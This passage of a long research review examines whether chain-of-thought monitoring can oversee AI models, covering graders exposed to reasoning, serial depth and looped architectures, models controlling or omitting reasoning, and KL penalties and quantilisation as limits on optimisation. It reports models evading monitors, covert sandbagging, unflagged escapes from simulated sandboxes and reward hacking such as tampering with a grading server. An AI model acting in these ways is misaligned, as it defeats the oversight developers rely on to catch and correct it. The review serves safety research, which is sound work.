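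Instruction-following problems, which require a response to meet stated constraints, helped the most. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the other three kinds of problem and then on instruction following, its peak score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without the extra stage. Part of the difference may come from the longer training. Training the smaller model on instruction following alone substantially reduced its performance on other tasks.

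Training on difficult problems reduced the benefit. After 400 steps, the smaller model scored 0.39 if trained on mathematics problems it could usually solve and 0.21 if trained on ones it usually failed. Letting it write longer responses during training also lowered its score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192, although it became slightly better at mathematics. Developers who want the strongest model have reasons to choose hard problems and long responses, so they may benefit less than these averages suggest.

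Xiong and colleagues looked inside the models to explain why monitorability rose. As it did, responses became less varied, and both the reasoning and the answers drew more on the prompt, but the answers did not draw more on the reasoning. Because the tests put their hints in the prompt, a model that pays closer attention to the prompt may mention more hints without relying more on its written reasoning. The researchers warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability". As a check, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer would match. For Qwen3-4B, the results mostly agreed with the hint tests, but for the smaller model the agreement varied by subject.

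The same attention to the prompt can explain why Yan and Hewitt saw the opposite result. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the reward matched the prompt, so a model that reasoned about the prompt also reasoned about what earned reward. When the reward and the prompt conflicted, reasoning about the prompt misled the monitor. If this explanation is right, ungraded reasoning is most informative when the developer has specified the reward correctly, and monitoring for reward hacking matters least in that case.

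### Selection and inherited reasoning

Developers can put pressure on the chain of thought without including it in a reward. Schulz points out that developers use monitors to find problems, compare training methods and decide which models to keep. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model. Two cheat and their chains of thought show it, one cheats without its chain of thought showing it, and seven don't cheat. If the developer discards the two that the monitor flags and releases one of the rest at random, the chance of releasing a model that cheats falls from 30% to 12.5%, but the one remaining model that cheats is one the monitor can't detect.

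This is still a good trade for the developer, and it applies much less selection pressure than reinforcement learning, which selects among millions of attempts. It becomes a worse trade if the developer repeats the process many times and treats a lack of flags from the monitor as proof that the problem is gone.

Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit habits of concealment even if its own reward never depends on the chain of thought. One reader of Redwood's review added that even if the earlier model hid nothing, fine-tuning on tidy examples might teach the new model that its reasoning should look nice. It is unclear how much either effect matters in practice.

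### Keeping the graders away from the text

Developers have also broken the policy by mistake. Redwood Research lists three occasions when Anthropic exposed reasoning to its graders. With Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid doing so. A technical error later exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Another error affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic traces the exposure to office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and technical tasks, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Redwood's post.

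The larger error would have been easy to find. Inspecting what the graders received in 100 random episodes would have had only about a 0.02% chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of missing an 8% exposure. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. For that, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

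Redwood concludes that the 8% exposure significantly reduces confidence that Mythos Preview's reasoning reveals its intent. It also acknowledges that Anthropic relied little on chain-of-thought monitoring when assessing the model's risks, so protecting the reasoning wasn't a top priority.

OpenAI's accident probably did little harm, but Redwood Research explains in its review why the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't. The two kinds disagreed about as often as two graders that didn't see the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. If two such graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

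The evidence is convincing only partly on its own, because some of OpenAI's claims rest on evidence it didn't share and readers have to trust the company on those. OpenAI did answer Redwood's most important questions in its post before publishing it, but Redwood says the post would not persuade a reader who suspected selective reporting. Redwood also warns against concentrating on accidents of this kind, since spillover and reasoning inherited from earlier models could plausibly do more damage.

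### What open-weight developers disclose

Developers that publish their models' parameters often describe their training in more detail, and several of them do grade or select reasoning. DeepSeek graded R1's chain of thought for harmlessness. MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained the reasoning of its M1 model against a reward model that turned out to favour length. M1 learned to write more, so the company had to keep recalibrating the reward model during training. Moonshot AI penalised long reasoning in Kimi K2 so heavily that it is at most a paragraph long.

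Other developers say less about their graders. Alibaba's account of Qwen3 doesn't specify whether the reward models in its last stage of training saw the reasoning, and neither does Nvidia's account of Llama Nemotron. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* checked three leading closed developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) against four indicators of how well monitoring works, and none disclosed all four.

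Alibaba does say that it filtered the examples of reasoning Qwen3 first learned from, removing those that showed guesswork, contradicted their own answer or made no sense. This probably makes the reasoning easier to read, but it may also make it less candid. The filter would remove an example in which a model openly guesses, but could keep one in which it guesses and then writes a confident argument.

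Many experiments on monitorability start from such models, including the Qwen3-4B that Xiong and colleagues used. A developer had therefore already filtered the models' reasoning before the researchers measured how it changes under training that leaves the chain of thought out of the reward.

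## Do more capable models still need to reason in words?

Hiding the chain of thought from graders protects what a model writes there, but it doesn't ensure that the model writes out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argued that a model must do so on hard enough tasks, because a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. The more a model can compute between one word and the next, the longer a chain can be before it has to be written out, and the amount models can compute between words rose sharply in 2026.

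### How much fits between two words

Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another between a model's input and its output. A model can do an enormous number of calculations at once, but only if they don't depend on each other. For example, it can check whether each of five years is divisible by 4 by running all five calculations at the same time. But if it has to start with 7 and apply 300 different operations in turn, it can't begin the 200th operation before finishing the 199th, unless there is a shortcut.

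In a transformer, each layer works on the results of the layer below, so a single pass through L layers has a serial depth of L. A longer prompt doesn't increase this, but writing does, because each new token goes back in at the bottom. After T tokens of reasoning, the serial depth behind the next token can reach

D = L × (T + 1)

A model with 100 layers and no written reasoning has a serial depth of 100. Each token it writes adds another pass through the layers, so after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the depth can be as much as 100,100. The text that links these passes carries little information. One token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal state that produced it consists of thousands of numbers.

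The formula counts steps but doesn't measure how much a model achieves in each. Two models with the same number of layers can differ greatly in this, because one may remember a result that the other has to work out, or may have learned to do in parallel what the other does in sequence. What a model can do without writing any reasoning (its no-CoT capability) can therefore rise even if its depth stays the same.

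### Looped layers and reasoning in vectors

Developers can also increase the depth itself. In a recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, each token goes through the same layers more than once before the model writes anything. Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. The output of the top layer goes back into the bottom one for a second pass, for 44 steps in all. Looping saves memory because the model stores parameters for only 22 layers, but it takes about as much computing as 44 separate layers. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass wasn't worth the extra computing. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

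Looping seems to add the kind of ability that a model would otherwise get from writing. In one experiment that Raschka describes, it barely changed how much information a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step mathematics. Another team trained a model with two opening layers, four that could repeat, and two closing ones. At 32 loops, these eight layers give a depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The model's performance on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight loops, while programming tasks and mathematical word problems benefited from more.

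A looped model still has to write down any intermediate result it needs after its last loop. Latent reasoning in continuous vectors removes this need too, because the model passes its internal state, a long list of numbers, directly to the next step, while an ordinary model passes on only the word it chose. Korbak recalls in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that ten years ago researchers expected to build agents that reasoned this way, which would have left people with only the agents' behaviour to judge.

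The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, passes on both the word and the internal state that produced it. Raschka reports that a small model built this way wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the difference disappeared after its developers trained it to follow instructions.

| Design | Serial depth with no written reasoning | What reaches the bottom layer at the next step |
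|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L | The word just written |
| Layers looped r times | r × L | The word just written |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | L | The word just written and the internal state behind it |

Looping lets a model do more reasoning outside the text, but only up to a limit. Passing the internal state from one token to the next removes that limit, because the depth of computation then grows with every token, regardless of the token's content. Such a model could in principle write a page of irrelevant words while reasoning in its internal state.

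### Models that could not control their own reasoning

Even a model that must reason in words could choose them to mislead a reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were very bad at controlling how they worded their reasoning. To measure this ability, the researchers built more than 13,000 tasks from existing test questions, each with an added instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid a certain keyword or end every sentence with a given word.

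The researchers tested 13 reasoning models. The worst followed the instruction in 0.1% of cases and the best in 15.4%. The reasoning often included a statement that the model was breaking the rule, after which the model kept breaking it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that would increase control, but the prompts they found worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

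Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. This was good news at the time, because developers were relying on longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning to improve their models. OpenAI cautioned that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low. The test also measures only obedience to a harmless request, and a model with its own reasons for hiding something might show more or less control.

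### GPT-6 Astra

This reassuring result held for only six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on 3 September, compares how often three of the company's models met such requests in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Comparing chains of similar length matters because short ones are easier to control.

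In one example, the researchers asked a physics question and told the models to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought debating the instruction and never followed it. Astra followed it from the first word and solved the problem. In another example, the researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. To do this, Astra had to control what it wrote and find the answer without any written reasoning.

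The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, measured both abilities separately. It expressed no-CoT capability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to solve mathematics problems that the model gets right half the time. Its test of control differs from OpenAI's, so the percentages in the first two rows can't be compared.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
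|---|---|---|
| Control requests met, OpenAI (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control requests met, AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon without written reasoning, AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

AISI had little time for its tests and warned that the last figure might be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. It also saw early signs that the reasoning gets harder to read later in long tasks.

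OpenAI concluded that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought, and it sometimes succeeded in evading monitors when researchers instructed it to. In some tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made the reasoning less revealing, which had not happened with Sol. Monitors that also saw the model's actions were much better at catching sabotage but bad at detecting deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). OpenAI says it probably couldn't catch sandbagging reliably if Astra did it covertly.

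OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but less so than it would have been a year earlier, because a model that reveals less could also receive fewer flags.

One result supports the argument that models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. OpenAI gave Astra a programming job and told it to solve a mathematics problem secretly at the same time. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it could not have solved them without writing. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside text about something else, and that the risk may be largely confined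 to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought.

That inference is slightly too optimistic. The monitor was looking for mathematics, and the model had to write all of the mathematics down. A harmful task might need a lot of written reasoning, only a small part of which would look suspicious. In the experiment by Bürger and colleagues, for example, the reasoning for thyroid diagnoses almost never mentioned the influence of the patient's sex. As no-CoT capability grows, a model can leave out larger pieces of its reasoning and still write down the rest.

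### The dispute over the cause

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. OpenAI has not confirmed the design, according to Raschka, who thinks the report is probably right. Critics feared that the company had started moving its models' reasoning out of the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in its current leading models, "including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Gizmodo reported that Korbak, who had worked on the controllability study at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture.

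Pachocki's figure is good evidence against the worst fear, that models reason at length in vectors, because a model that did so would be far deeper than GPT-4. But the figure is compatible with looping, since Nanbeige's second pass exactly doubles its depth. Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

Raschka doubts that looping did much to obscure the reasoning, because more capable models make fewer mistakes and so have less to write, as a well-prepared student needs less scrap paper in an exam. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, and nobody had thought Sol uninterpretable because it used fewer. This reasonably explains why Astra writes less, but not why it has so much more control over what it does write.

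The size of the jump is the strongest reason to suspect that something else changed. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which predates Astra, found that the time horizon without written reasoning had been doubling about every 373 days. It was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030 if the trend continued. The increase from Sol's 3.6 minutes to Astra's 30.9 is slightly more than three doublings, which would take over three years at that rate. Even at the fastest rate within Redwood's margin of error, a doubling every 167 days, it would take about 17 months. The comparison is rough because Redwood used many kinds of task, while AISI used only competition mathematics, where the score may be inflated.

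Controllability doesn't track intelligence very well either. In October 2026, Cheng reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody had known this because the test didn't exist when the model came out. Even the weaker Gemini models generally had more control than OpenAI's. Intelligence alone wouldn't explain why an older model is ahead of all the newer ones, so how each company builds or trains its models probably matters too.

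OpenAI's own account leaves room for this. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and says that its ability to rely on it is diminishing. The essay gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the line between graded and ungraded text has become blurred.
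- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

Supervising the messages is a matter of training, and it resembles the spillover that Drori, Marks and colleagues described, in which pressure on a model's output also changes its reasoning. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much each cause contributed, and outsiders can't work that out from a finished model. Redwood Research has proposed that companies show outside experts the full results of their monitorability tests and let them run their own, including tests of how the results vary with architecture and training method.

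If a second pass through the layers caused most of the damage, OpenAI could leave that pass out of its next model, but if the damage came from better pretraining, there is no obvious part to remove.

### Better imitation, less writing

In November 2026, OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle measured the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data on no-CoT capability and controllability, and tried to separate one cause from another.

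| What changes | What it can increase |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text in pretraining | No-CoT capability |
| Some changes of architecture | No-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability |
| Training on text written by models | Controllability |

Architecture can therefore make a difference, however much it contributed in Astra's case. The finding on reinforcement learning reverses the hopeful result from March, in which more reinforcement learning meant less control. That result came from a small model trained only on mathematics, so it may never have been a good guide to the far larger and more varied training of a leading model.

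Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out by default, and a model that can control what its chain of thought says may have no reason to do so. OpenAI nonetheless concluded from the combined results that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

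The finding about pretraining is the most awkward for anyone who hopes that imitation keeps reasoning in view. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(L / N)

Here L is the total loss that pretraining reduces and N is the number of tokens. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to 1/6, its perplexity falls to 6. Lower perplexity means the model imitates text better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues from a collection of evidence that lower perplexity consistently makes models more capable without chain of thought, and asks all the leading companies to publish how perplexity and this capability are related in their models, as OpenAI has done.

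Human text has taught models to reason in readable English. It also teaches them, more slowly, to reason without writing out the steps, probably because people leave most of their thinking out of what they write. For example, a textbook may include "it follows that x = 7" but omit the algebra. To predict the 7 with confidence, a model has to do that algebra in a single pass through its layers. Training rewards better predictions, so it rewards the model for doing more of this unwritten work.

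Pachocki describes the appeal of chain-of-thought monitoring as the chance to monitor the capability that a model gains from reasoning in text. This doesn't cover what the model can do before it writes, and Pachocki says that a model won't necessarily learn to write about bad tendencies that don't depend on its chain of thought. Redwood estimates that GPT-5.5 could already do, without writing out its reasoning, what took o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, about 1,500 tokens of written reasoning.

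The same goes for keeping a model's methods human-like. The computation inside a forward pass need not follow steps that a person would recognise. If outcome-based reinforcement learning finds a strange method that fits within one pass, the reward will strengthen it, and the method may never appear in the text. A single pass is short, which leaves little room for elaborate strategies, but that room is growing.

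### The trend by December

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to map how people oversee AI systems and how oversight might become harder. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

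Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is about 40 minutes by the report's estimate, which is somewhat above the system card's and roughly seven times the previous best. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though according to 凤凰网 they still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI had explicitly told the models what to leave out, and has no figures for how often models do so unprompted in ordinary use.

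If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, developers can still monitor its actions, but AISI found signs of weakness in that method too. It asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with 32% for another new model, which AISI did not identify, and less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

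The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated series of actions. Similarly, when Astra did mathematics in secret, the monitor always noticed work that took a lot of reasoning. Long and complicated misbehaviour still leaves evidence in both the text and the actions. Monitors increasingly miss misbehaviour that a model can carry out in a few steps, and more capable models need fewer steps.

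### Reading the numbers instead

Some of the missing evidence may be available inside the model. Each layer passes numbers called activations to the next layer, whether or not the model writes anything. Pachocki wants to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to the network's internals, and to train these monitors on a large scale.

A monitor of this kind could replace the chain of thought when we know in advance what to look for. Given enough examples of a model using a hint and not using one, it might learn to tell the two apart from the activations alone, even when the model needed no written reasoning to answer. It could also be used to detect sandbagging, which may involve no suspicious action. The method would not depend on the model reasoning in words, so there would still be activations to analyze if developers moved to latent reasoning.

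A monitor trained on a model's activations would be a poor replacement for open-ended reading of its chain of thought. A person reading the chain of thought can notice "Let's hack" without searching for it, and can follow a plan from one step to the next. If the monitor were trained to recognise hints, someone would have to suspect each further kind of misbehaviour and collect examples of it before the monitor could be trained to detect it. This is hardest for a strategy nobody has thought of.

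## Does readable reasoning limit how hard a model optimises?

Readable reasoning can help people notice an extreme strategy, but it doesn't limit how strongly training can favour one. By contrast, a model that only copies people rarely uses extreme strategies, even ones that nobody has thought to look for, because people rarely use them.

### A limit on how often

Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a in some situation, and P(a) the probability that the model does. The model is then P(a) / D(a) times as likely as a person to take the action. For a perfect imitator, this ratio is 1 for every action. Outcome-based training can make it much higher. For example, if people take an action one time in a million and it earns the most reward, a model trained perfectly on that reward takes it every time, so the ratio is a million.

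If the ratio never exceeds some number F, the model's expected harm can't exceed F times the human level:

Σ P(a) h(a) ≤ F × Σ D(a) h(a)

where h(a) is the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. The developer has to know F but doesn't have to know h. The guarantee therefore covers harms that nobody has thought of, as long as people seldom cause them.

### Choosing from the best of what people would do

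Pure imitation sets F at 1 but makes no use of the reward. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a compromise called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser ranks the actions a person might take by how well it expects them to score. It keeps the top fraction q, weighting each action by how often people take it, and picks at random from those. When q = 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always picking the top-ranked action that a person might take.

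Each action that survives the cut becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action drops to zero. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, writes the limit as

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the human level, or 100 times for q = 0.01.

Suppose that one programmer in a million, asked for the leap-year function, would break into the grading server and change the recorded result. Changing the result earns full marks, so this response is not filtered out. With q = 0.01, its probability rises to at most 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. A model that maximised the reward might hack the server every time.

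The random choice matters because always picking the best action would make that action certain, however rarely people take it. Taylor showed that no strategy with the same limit on harm has a higher expected score. MIRI also discusses an old objection that a system aiming for good enough results might build a second system that maximises. A quantiliser would be unlikely to do this if people hardly ever do.

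The limit weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If an agent quantilises three actions in a row with q = 0.01, a particular sequence can be a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as it would be from a person. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this multiplication, but then the developer needs a good estimate of how likely people are to follow each plan.

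Carey found that the guarantee also depends on the part of the developer's true aim that the reward leaves out. The guarantee holds if actions mostly harm that part and there is a cap on how much they can benefit it. If the effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, they may offset each other on average when people act, but a quantiliser might keep the very bad actions and discard the very good ones. In that case, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

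Carey also tried quantilisers on three simple games with faulty rewards. One game rewarded a simulated hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and the agent trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers achieved better true scores than the maximisers in all three games. But a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. In the other two games, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

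### Charging the model for departures

Language model developers have used a related method, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It charges the model for departing from its imitative starting point. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(P‖D)

where D is now the starting model and KL(P‖D) is the average, over the outputs the trained model writes, of log(P / D). The weight β sets the price of departing. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard result for the best possible solution:

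P(y) = D(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model. This is because the exponential is always between 1 and exp(1/β), so Z, its average over the starting model's outputs, is at least 1. The limit is about 2.7 times when β = 1. When β = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times, enough to raise the probability of the break-in from one in a million to about one in 45. A β of about 0.22 gives roughly the same limit as a quantiliser with q = 0.01.

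If the reward is pass or fail, a second limit applies however small β is. As β approaches zero, the best solution approaches the starting model with all its failures removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. In the original leap-year example, four of sixteen attempts passed, and one of those four looked up stored answers. Removing the failures makes each passing attempt four times as likely, so the lookup trick rises from one attempt in sixteen to one in four. A quantiliser with q = 0.25 would give the same result.

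This second limit is strict on easy tasks but very loose on hard ones, where developers most want reinforcement learning to help. If the starting model succeeds only once in a million attempts, training can make a successful output a million times as likely.

Both limits describe the ideal solution, which a real network may be unable to represent. Dymetman argues that in that case a small β pushes training to concentrate probability on a few successful outputs. In one of the paper's examples, three of five possible outputs are correct, and together they have a probability of 0.5. The filtered model would double the probability of each correct output. But if training can reach only certain other distributions, a small β can favour one that raises a single correct output almost fivefold, from 0.18 to 0.88, because that distribution gives correct outputs a slightly higher total probability.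 Dymetman thinks this helps explain why reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve in many attempts.

### How current training treats the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the most advanced language models used a KL penalty. The developers of several open models have since weakened or abandoned it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it in the training formula but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. The Allen Institute for AI removed it from its open model, and *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it "a common practice" that allows less restricted updates without destabilising training. Xiaomi also removed the penalty, which according to *MiMo* (2025) "effectively unleashes the full potential of the policy model".

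Developers who keep the penalty often do so more for stability than for safety. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a widely used training method collapsed without the penalty when reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty in those runs had a weight of 0.04 and measured the distance from a recent snapshot of the same model, not from a model trained to imitate people. Because the snapshot is updated during training, small departures can accumulate. If an output can become three times as likely in each of ten rounds, it can become about 59,000 times as likely overall.

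Even with a fixed reference, a weight of 0.04 would allow an increase of about 72 billion times if rewards ran from 0 to 1. In a test on school mathematics, *Target Policy Optimization* used a weight of 0.001, which sets no practical limit. These factors are only rough because the training method rescales rewards, but weights this small clearly don't set a ceiling.

DeepSeek has since brought back a kind of imitation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with reinforcement learning, then using on-policy distillation in place of a later stage of reinforcement learning. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own text and learns to match the specialists' predictions for it. The new model is therefore imitating models that have already learned from rewards, and any inhuman methods they picked up can pass to it.

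### Why readability and step rewards set no limit

A readability reward changes which outputs score well, but it doesn't limit how strongly training can favour them. Suppose a developer adds a readability score between 0 and 1 to a reward of 1 for passing the tests, with no KL penalty. One plan passes and is clear enough to earn the maximum reward of 2, but the model initially produces it only one time in a million. If every other passing plan is slightly harder to read, perfect training makes the model produce that rare plan every time.

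Adding the readability score to training that has a KL penalty loosens the formal limit. The total reward now runs from 0 to 2, so an output can become up to exp(2/β) times as likely. With β = 0.1, the limit rises from about 22,000 to about 485 million. In practice, a reward for ordinary English probably keeps a model's wording closer to its starting point, since the model already wrote that way. A developer could restore the old limit by doubling β, but the limit would still come from the KL penalty.

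Step rewards work the same way. OpenAI describes a simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100° that its model found only once in a thousand attempts. Each step would satisfy a grader, so training on step scores could make the model find that solution routinely.

Using step scores to select among finished solutions limits optimisation. An output can be selected from n attempts only if it appears among them, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. When OpenAI used its process reward model to choose among 1,860 solutions, no solution could become more than 1,860 times as likely. Training on the same scores would have removed that limit. Relying on an overseer's approval doesn't set a limit either, because training can still favour the best-rated action arbitrarily strongly.

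| Method | Largest increase in an output's probability | What one in a million can become |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | One in a million |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 2.7 times | One in 370,000 |
| Quantilisation, q = 0.01 | 100 times | One in 10,000 |
| Choosing the best of 1,860 attempts | 1,860 times | One in 540 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 22,000 times | One in 45 |
| Training on outcomes, readability or steps, with no penalty | No limit | Certain |

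The figures for the KL penalty assume ideal training and rewards between 0 and 1.

### Reading a plan and stopping it

The best argument for readable reasoning as a substitute is that it lets a monitor catch harmful plans, whether or not it limits what a model attempts. An elaborate plan has to pass through the text, so someone can stop it before it does any harm. The number of harmful plans that get through is then what matters, and a good monitor could keep it low even if the model optimises without restraint.

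If training has made the break-in certain, a monitor would have to catch 99.99% of attempts to keep the break-in rate down to the quantiliser's one in ten thousand. In favourable conditions, METR's detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue. A monitor that missed the other 0.7% would let through seventy times as many break-ins as the quantiliser.

That comparison leaves out the monitor's greatest advantage, which is that it alerts developers to the first break-in it catches, so they can withdraw the model and repair the task. A quantiliser that breaks in once in ten thousand tasks gives no warning before or after. The monitor would miss two break-ins in a row only about once in 20,000 times if its misses were independent, but they may not be, because a model that repeats a plan will probably give it the same misleading text each time.

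All this assumes that the model has to write down the harmful part of its plan, that someone acts before the plan is finished and, most importantly, that the reader understands what the plan would do. The first assumption holds for fewer plans as models come to need fewer words to reason. A ceiling on probabilities works even if nobody understands a strategy, but a monitor has to recognise the strategy as dangerous.

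### Mathematics as a generous test

AI mathematics in 2026 shows how well people can keep up with a model's written reasoning in unusually good conditions. A proof is supposed to contain everything needed to establish its result. Its readers are experts who don't have to decide within minutes, and the proof assistant Lean can check a formal version. A model doing mathematics also has little incentive to hide the purpose of its proof.

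On 11 September 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems, but they object that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that problems are increasingly being solved without it.

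The declaration describes how mathematicians used to build understanding of a famous solution by giving talks about it, discussing it and simplifying it, until eventually a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up that isolates the new ideas and credits earlier work. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, warns that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding.

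Some of this is about haste and credit, and better write-ups would help. Mathematicians also disagree about how much to prioritise understanding. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He agrees that there is a crisis but doesn't want to call either attitude wrong.

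Gowers reports that his group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models can now do this without those insights, so the group has lost one of its main motives for the work. A model can therefore write a proof that follows human conventions even though its developers never built in an account of how people find proofs.

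Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less worried. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Nguyen argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians took decades to classify the finite simple groups, and the proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work.

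This is a fair reply about mathematics, where a result can be safe to use before anyone understands it well, but it is less reassuring about oversight. If people gradually accept as understood whatever a large enough group can interpret in time, the standard for recognisable reasoning will shift as the models change, whereas an imitation ceiling is fixed by the human data. There may also be no time for a large group to study an agent's plan, and no program like Lean can certify that a plan is harmless.

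Published proofs show that models have solved problems people had failed to solve, even when the result had to be in a form people can check. But the proofs don't show how easily people could follow the chains of thought that led to them.

### How firm is the ceiling itself?

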